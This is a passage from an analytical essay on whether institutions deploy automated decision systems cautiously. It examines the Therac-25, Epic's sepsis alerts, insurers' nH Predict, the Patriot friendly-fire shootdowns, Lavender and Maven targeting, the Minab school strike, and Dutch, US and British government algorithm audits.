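- March 1986, Texas: AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock.

Three weeks later the Tyler machine overdosed a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator worked out how to reproduce the malfunction by typing quickly, and AECL finally accepted that the software was at fault. It told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to make corrections. But a different programming error caused another fatal overdose in Washington state in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the machine until February, 20 months after the first accident.

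The FDA did not test the Therac-25 before AECL sold it. US rules allowed a manufacturer to market a device by showing that it was equivalent to one already on sale, and AECL did this even though it had replaced hardware protection with software. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to speed trim similarly made the system appear less new. Regulators that concentrate on new features depend heavily on manufacturers to identify them.

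Hospitals also did not have to report accidents to the FDA until Congress passed a law in 1990, so each clinic could believe its accident was the only one. AECL eventually added independent hardware that shut off the beam.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, an American company, sells software that many hospitals use to keep patients' records. It added a tool that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the tool by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first large independent test of it.

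The researchers examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, and checked whether the alert came before the sepsis began.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

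The tool missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the tool scored the first higher 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

One reason for the difference was that the tool's inputs included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so in old records the order is a strong sign of sepsis. A model that learns this will do well in a test on those records, but in a working hospital its score rises after the doctor has already noticed the problem. In 2024 another Michigan team measured this effect in about 77,000 patients. The tool ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay,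 but only 53% when they used scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection.

Epic objected that the 2021 study left out the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the tool on, and pointed to a health system where patients had been less likely to die after it introduced the tool. Results from one hospital don't show how the tool performed everywhere. The study also did not measure whether anyone was harmed. A doctor could still recognise sepsis without an alert, and often did. The more likely problems were wasted time and staff learning to ignore alerts.

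In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slow in dangerous work because errors like the antibiotic input are hard to find in complex models, and they use this tool as their example. But Epic's model was a form of regression, one of the simple methods that they treat as a sign of caution, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had published a large independent test. A hospital could have done what the Michigan researchers did, since their study used only existing hospital records.

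The case is therefore better evidence of fast adoption than of slow. It does fit a narrower version of their view, because Epic gave the tool little authority, letting it alert a doctor but not start or withhold treatment. Hospitals were careless about testing the tool but fairly cautious about what they let it do.

Regulators had played almost no part, since the tool reached hospitals without FDA clearance. In 2022 the FDA published guidance that generally treats software that warns of sepsis as a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. From January 2025 a separate federal rule required suppliers of certified record systems to tell hospitals how their predictive tools were built and tested, but at the end of that year the health department proposed dropping much of the requirement.

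Epic released a new version in 2022. It relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes addressed the faults that the researchers had found, but they came after years of use.

### Software that helps insurers refuse care

A program that helps an insurer decide whether to pay for treatment is not a medical device, so it does not need FDA approval, even though a refusal can end the treatment. Insurers also gain directly when such a program wrongly refuses payment. Under Medicare Advantage, private companies insure older and disabled Americans for a fixed monthly payment from the government, and keep much of what they do not spend on care.

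UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a program called nH Predict, which compared each patient with millions of earlier ones to estimate how long the patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the lawsuit, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year after the insurer stopped paying.

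UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict did not make coverage decisions but was a guide for informing families and carers about the help a patient might need. The company said its coverage decisions followed Medicare's rules. But the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and later within 1%. If so, the program had a great deal of authority in practice. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families continue with two, including breach of contract, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

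The lawsuit also claims that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. As with Michigan's appeals, this is not the error rate for all refusals. The share of refusals that patients appeal may matter more, and the lawsuit puts it at about 0.2%. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the insurer would save money on the other 9,982 refusals whether or not they were correct. KFF, a health research group, found a much higher appeal rate for all refusals of advance approval in Medicare Advantage in 2023, but it was still only about 12%. Insurers reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed.

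Other insurers have given similar answers. Humana, which faces a lawsuit over the same program, said it keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses AI. The news organisation ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had signed off more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI. It also said that nobody had gone without care because it reviewed these claims after treatment, but patients could still be billed for that treatment.

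Medicare's rules have become stricter. Since January 2024, insurers have had to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and the agency that runs Medicare has told them that an algorithm's prediction alone is not enough to end care.

The same agency is now testing automated review in the traditional programme, which it runs itself and has seldom required advance approval for. A six-year pilot called WISeR began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and some nerve stimulators. Doctors who do not request approval in advance have their claims reviewed before payment.

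The agency has reason to look for waste, as Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. It also started with a few treatments in six states and left out emergency care, a much more gradual rollout than Robodebt's. But the companies receive a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, and doctors' groups and members of Congress from both parties object that this rewards wrongful refusals. The agency replies that it adjusts the payments for accuracy and speed, audits the companies' decisions and lets doctors resubmit requests without limit. Its main assurance is that a licensed clinician, not the software, must make every decision to refuse.

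## Does human approval restrain the machine? Military targeting

Armed forces say that a person makes the final decision in automated targeting, and Medicare says much the same about its pilot. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their predictions, but the broader caution assumption covers it. How far human approval restrains a machine depends on how much time the person has, what they can find out, and whether they can realistically refuse.

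### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects and shows them to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends out a coded signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which allied aircraft answer automatically. A crew member must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

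On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software told its crew in Kuwait that an approaching object was an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The object seemed to be coming straight at them and did not answer the signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen.

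A British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification friend-or-foe system had probably failed and that the battery software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's crew had trained mainly to react to threats rather than to recognise false alarms. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the battery was working largely alone and the crew knew little about allied flights nearby.

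Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software had falsely reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, which was not an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

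The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time for discussion. But in 30 days of war Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so few real missiles, many alarms would be false even if the software were excellent. Suppose it detects every missile and mistakes only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would then raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third would be wrong. Patriots actually fired at 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were allied aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

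There was a serious argument for firing quickly. According to a class presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), one type of Iraqi missile took only three to four minutes to arrive. The presentation estimated that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, whereas shooting down an allied aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken launch would kill two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 0.2%. But the Tornado looked like a weapon aimed at a radar, which would have endangered the battery rather than a city, so the two risks were much closer in size. Reliable identification would have reduced the need to choose between them.

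The Army knew that its identification system was unreliable. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will and money to fix it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that also reported that too few aircraft had been correctly identified in past tests. The who-pays view expects armies to take extra care with their own side's lives. That care was not enough here, although the dead belonged to an allied air force and another American service, not to the Army itself.

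The Army did investigate what its crews could reasonably do. The general in charge of its air and missile defence centre asked for a study of human performance in addition to the official inquiry. The Defense Science Board recommended giving crews more control, which would require new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

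### Why people defer to machines

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Students tracked a moving target in a simulated flying task while watching gauges for certain events. Some had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do, and others had only the gauges. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

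Students who had the aid stopped looking when it announced nothing, so they responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they obeyed about 65% of the time, disregarding gauges that showed it was wrong.

These were students, and no lives were at stake, though Mosier and Skitka had found similar errors among professional pilots in a simulator. In a follow-up experiment by the same researchers, participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, and found that how far people deferred to AI depended partly on how much they knew about it. Training and personal responsibility can therefore help, but only if an organisation provides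 them.

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some required that officials be free to override the computer, and some required their involvement to be "meaningful". He argues as follows:

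1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research shows that people often cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so governments can adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too dangerous.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan.

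A human check may still have some value despite his argument, since Michigan's investigators seem to have prevented some false accusations. His remedy is also harder to apply to armies, which keep their methods secret and may have to adopt a system in the middle of a war. They could still use exercises to test how often officers catch planted errors, without publishing anything about the targets.

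### Lavender in Gaza

A Patriot crew had to decide quickly because a missile might have been minutes away. An officer choosing which people to bomb in their homes usually has more time, so a very short check is more likely to be the army's choice.

Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published that April, reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous. They had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. They said the army used a system called Lavender to find members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and described a process with these steps:

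1. Staff gave the software information about people they already believed to be militants.
2. The software looked for features that these people shared, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses.
3. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. The army chose a cut-off, and people above it became possible targets.
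5. An officer briefly checked each name. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, then signalled when the person had gone home, where the air force could bomb him.

The list contained up to 37,000 people, and the number changed with the cut-off and with whom the army counted as a militant. The training data included people who worked for Hamas's internal security ministry, and one officer thought this made the software more likely to pick civilians.

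According to the sources, the army tested Lavender before relying on it. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90% were right. The army then gave general permission to use Lavender's lists. The people Lavender wrongly selected included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

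An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed by mistake. The true rate could have been higher or lower, though lowering the cut-off would presumably have raised it by adding more doubtful cases than the ones staff had tested. The test was better than anything Australian officials did for Robodebt, but the army did not respond to the 10% error rate by adding a thorough check of each name.

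One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. He described himself as having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so the check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. The report states that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or why the machine had chosen someone (reproduced in Longreads, 2024).

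Human policy choices also increased the harm from each mistake. Two sources said that early in the war the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. They said it usually used unguided bombs on these targets to avoid wasting expensive ones on unimportant people. If this is accurate, it supports the who-pays view, because the army saved its expensive bombs while accepting many deaths among people who could not hold it to account. Officers also described constant pressure to supply more targets, which fits the incentives view.

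The policy explanation from the Dutch case applies here too, because officers could have followed the same rules without software. But the sources said that, in earlier operations, the army had bombed people at home only if they were senior militants, and that staff had checked each case at length. Staff could not have checked tens of thousands of people this way. As in Michigan, the software removed a limit that staff time had imposed.

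The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described the system at issue as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must independently check that a strike on each target would comply with international law and the military's own restrictions.

There is some public evidence that software of this kind exists. The Guardian reported on a talk in February 2023 by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described software that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said the unit had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also said that people, not the software, made the decisions.

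The list of 37,000, the 10% error rate and the 20-second checks all come from the anonymous accounts. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared these accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's article does not independently confirm them. The six officers could have described their own experience accurately, but it may not be typical of the whole army. The main dispute is whether officers treated a name on the list as a decision or as a reason to investigate, and outsiders would need the military's records to settle it.

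### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the search for targets. According to Democracy Now!, Google helped at first but withdrew after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over.

The resulting Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, the system also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack and with what weapons. A planner can click on a target and drag it through the stages of approval, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

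On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Americans struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, and 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Washington Post (2026). A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long people spent on each target, because many teams worked at once and could have prepared targets before the war.

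The buildings they hit on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was on the same block as buildings belonging to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site had once been part of their base, The New York Times (2026) reported.

The number of deaths is uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175. In all three accounts, most of the dead were children.

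### Why the missile hit a school

The best-supported explanation is that US Central Command took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to preliminary findings from the military's investigation that sources described to CNN. Satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance added since then, and public information showed a school there.

The Decoder reports that a military analyst had written a note identifying the building as a school, but that the military missed it. The relevant databases were not connected, and the agency's move to a newer one was running late. If the report is right, the military had the correct information but did not get it to the people who approved the strike.

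The pace of targeting helps to explain why nobody checked again. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

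AI seems unlikely to have directly caused the school strike in Minab. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources blamed human error. Early reports had suggested that Anthropic's chatbot Claude chose the target, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that it apparently played no decisive part. Critics point out that Maven identified objects correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures, which Air Force Times takes from a 2024 report, may not describe the 2026 version. They also measure how well the software recognises objects in images, whereas the mistake in Minab seems to have been a wrong entry in a database.

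The US military has made this kind of mistake without modern AI. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because CIA officers had used a faulty method to locate a Yugoslav military agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such mistakes also listed the embassy at the wrong location. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but his warning did not stop the attack.

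Old data, a missed note and haste are compatible explanations. The database put the school on the list, the note could have removed it, and the warnings gave commanders a reason to look again. Maven may still have contributed indirectly if faster planning let commanders attack more places than analysts could recheck. Nobody has shown that it did, and commanders who wanted a large first strike might have skipped the checks even without Maven.

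The case also shows that, besides time, an approver needs information the system didn't use. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong because of old data. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes using fresh satellite images would leave two, while one who consults the same old database may approve all ten, however long they spend on each file. Semafor made a similar point about Minab, writing that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

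The Decoder reports that some experts want more automation, with software comparing target lists against public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person. This is sensible, because software can check thousands of old entries without getting tired. But the Pentagon's software had already warned about old information and commanders went ahead anyway, so a better warning will not help much if they can dismiss it without giving a reason.

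The Pentagon had also cut staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Newswav, summarising an investigation by ProPublica, reports that the Trump administration had cut back several programmes for protecting civilians before the war. Wes Bryant, a former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, lost his job in those cuts. The cuts made the centre less likely to catch the error, though it might have missed it even without them.

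### Investigations after the strike

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that a missile had hit the school. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible.

By early July, commanders had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved, although those interviews could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while they were still attacking Iran. A US official, however, said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took a long time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military.

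The investigators submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. Democratic senators demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections.

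The UN mission reported in September that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack next door. This is compatible with the old-database explanation, because planners can aim precisely at a building they have misidentified. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike elsewhere. The White House rejected the report, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

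The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military. Human Rights Watch argues that the United States' reliance on outdated intelligence shows it failed to do so. The law allows for honest mistakes, so it matters whether commanders knew their information was old. Cohen's sources say the commanders had been warned.

### What the rules require

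The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each strike, although officials often summarise it as keeping a human in control.

On paper, the 2023 version covers most of the five safeguards. It requires realistic testing, limits on how long and over what area a weapon can operate, controls that trained operators can understand, and a way to switch the weapon on and off. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

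The directive would have done little about the cases above. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve falls outside that definition, so the directive would not require senior review for a system like Maven or an American equivalent of Lavender. Patriot's automatic mode fits the definition, but the directive does not require senior review for supervised systems that defend bases against sudden missile attacks. There are good reasons for this exemption, because such systems are old and defensive, and sometimes have to act before a person could approve. But the Patriot shootdowns are among the clearest cases of such a system killing people on its own side.

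In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the two countries' 2024 statement about human control of nuclear launch. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control".

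Neither government's written statements included the agreement that Bessent described, and he did not define "involved". The crew that shot down the Tornado was involved, and so was the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name. A stricter agreement could set a minimum time for each review or require reviewers to consult a second source of information, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. The satellite images that let a government count missile launchers cannot show whether anyone examined a target before approving the strike.

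## Are the known failures a fair sample?

Robodebt, Knight Capital and the 737 MAX are well known because they failed badly enough to prompt investigations, whereas a benefits system that pays the right people on time doesn't lead to a royal commission.

### What a list of scandals leaves out

This selection effect distorts the record in both directions. Safe systems attract no attention, which makes carelessness look more common than it is. But the record also misses careless organisations that were lucky enough to do no harm, and those whose harm nobody traced to a machine. Someone who loses a benefit, for example, may blame the law, an official or their own paperwork.

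Suppose that journalists and inquiries have exposed 20 careless deployments. If 200 comparable systems exist, 10% were careless, but if there are 20,000, the figure is only 0.1%. Both calculations assume that every careless deployment has come to light. Suppose instead that:

- one careless deployment in five does serious harm
- somebody traces the harm to the system in half of those cases
- one in five of the traced cases leads to an inquiry or a major news story.

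The chance that a careless deployment becomes known is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or one in 50, so 20 scandals would imply about 1,000 careless deployments.

| Careless deployments that become known | Total implied by 20 scandals | Share of 200 systems | Share of 20,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 10% | 0.1% |
| One in 5 | 100 | 50% | 0.5% |
| One in 50 | 1,000 | Impossible | 5% |

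The same 20 scandals could mean that half of all deployments are careless or that almost none are.

The chance of exposure also differs between sectors and countries. Investigators examine nearly every airliner crash but very few wrong benefit decisions, so the number of scandals in a sector is a poor guide to how careful it is. Most of the best-documented failures happened in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, where courts, journalists and parliaments can force agencies to hand over documents. Failures are less likely to become public under a government that permits no inquiries.

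One way round the problem is to choose systems without regard to whether they have failed, and then check their safeguards. Government auditors have started to do this.

### Dutch audits of 2022 and 2024

The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), checked nine algorithms that different public bodies were using. Three met all its basic requirements. The police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that an algorithm was judging passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

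The auditors chose algorithms that affected many people and carried a high risk of irresponsible use, and they wanted a range of policy areas. The 67% failure rate is therefore probably too high for government algorithms in general, though it may be a fair guide to the risky ones. The sample was also so small that even if the auditors had picked the nine algorithms at random, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. And failing the audit is much less serious than causing a scandal, since poor control over staff access may never hurt anyone.

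Two years later the court asked 70 government organisations to list every AI system they were using, were testing or had recently stopped using. It chose organisations whose work affects the public, and all of them replied. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. The court's full report in Dutch, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), shows how many of the systems in use or on trial had a documented risk assessment.

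| Risk assessment | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Organisation did not know | 74 | 26% |

The share without an assessment was therefore between 28% and 54%. Organisations did better with the 30 systems they considered high-risk, about two-thirds of which had an assessment. This modestly supports the view that organisations take more care when the danger is greater. Some of the roughly ten high-risk systems without an assessment may have been early experiments, because several organisations planned to assess a system only when they put it into service.

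Testing after launch was also patchy. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that for 35% of the systems in use, the organisation did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand.

The organisations reported these figures themselves, and the court did not check them. It warned that organisations have an incentive to classify a system as low-risk, because the AI Act then imposes fewer duties. Three organisations put software for comparing fingerprints into three different risk categories, although they may have been using it for different purposes. The survey also excluded military systems and systems that do not learn from data, so it would not have included one like Robodebt.

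### American agencies and their deadline

The United States has a larger inventory and a stricter rule. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, gave federal agencies 365 days to add safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. Small, short pilots were exempt.

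Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally by AI Analytics, covers all 445. Agencies reported that they had tested 45 before use and were still testing 82, and they gave no answer for 318.

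A blank field is weak evidence that nobody did the test. The 445 include systems that agencies had not yet launched, and agencies still had some time before the deadline when they compiled the 2025 inventory. Some checks may also go unrecorded. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general for the IRS, the tax agency, looked at five cases and found no testing documents for four. But staff told the inspectors that they had been checking data quality, and managers admitted that they had not made documenting it a priority. Five cases are too few to describe the whole agency, and undocumented checks are hard for others to verify or repeat.

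Agencies' responses to the 3 April 2026 deadline are better evidence of how much care they take. FedScoop questioned 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended everything that fell short. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. The reclassification may well have been right, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. Five large departments, including Justice, Health and Homeland Security, neither published an update nor replied.

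In its July update, Homeland Security filled in most of the missing fields, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), but some changes reduced what the public could see. The border agency downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system from the rules. Congress's auditors had found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, but the entries disclosed little about how well the immigration tools worked, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

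As in the Netherlands, each agency decides which of its own systems count as high-risk. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded and eight that they had upgraded. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and in September 2026 its inspector general asked it to classify its systems better (Bracken, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories, so the figures leave out military targeting.

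Brookings also describes a culture of risk aversion that slows adoption. Among AI uses for which agencies reported a development stage, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet in use. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions adopt AI slowly, but slow adoption is not necessarily careful. An agency can take two years to get a budget and a contract approved and still launch without a proper test.

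Despite their faults, the two inventories help estimate how many systems could have failed. Dutch organisations counted 30 high-risk systems and American agencies 445. If those numbers are even roughly right, a rich country has tens or hundreds of comparable government AI systems, and a handful of scandals would be a substantial share of them. But the worst welfare scandals involved simple rules as well as AI, and nobody has counted all the government software that applies simple rules.

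### The British housing benefit model

In Britain, campaigners obtained evidence about a benefits algorithm by requesting it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used the algorithm to pick out housing benefit claims that might be wrong, which local councils then reviewed. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that the algorithm had wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people over three years. About two-thirds of the claims it marked as high-risk were correct.

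The department had run a pilot first. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, reports in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that two out of three high-risk claimants in the pilot were receiving the wrong amount. The department used that result to justify launching the system nationally. In real use, only about one in three were receiving the wrong amount, so the pilot had made the model look about twice as accurate as it was.

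Big Brother Watch puts the cost of the unnecessary checks at £4.4 million, or about £22 for each person wrongly flagged. The department had little financial reason to improve the model, because this cost was low and the claimants bore the lost time and worry. But the harm was much smaller than in the Dutch scandal, because a flag led to a review rather than an automatic debt. About 100,000 of the flagged claims, or one in three, were in fact wrong. Whether that is a good result depends on how many errors a random check would have found.

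The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already looked into algorithms in the welfare system. *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*, by its deputy commissioner (Bonner, 2023), reported no evidence that the algorithms caused claimants "any harms or financial detriment". Bonner added that people were meaningfully involved before any final decision on benefits. DWP's annual report stated the finding on harm slightly more weakly, as no evidence of "undue harm".

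The ICO published this in January 2023, 17 months before the 200,000 figure came out, so it did not assess that figure. ICO (2023) confirmed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that the inquiry considered relevant DWP systems. The inquiry also covered software suppliers and 11 councils, which the regulator chose by location and size of benefits workload. This was a better way to choose cases than waiting for complaints. But according to the ICO's heavily redacted *Inquiry Closure Record*, the regulator mainly sent these organisations questions and reviewed their answers. It did not use its legal powers, and it published no figure for how many systems lacked basic checks. An organisation that has not measured its false positives cannot report them, so finding no evidence of harm in its answers is only weak reassurance.

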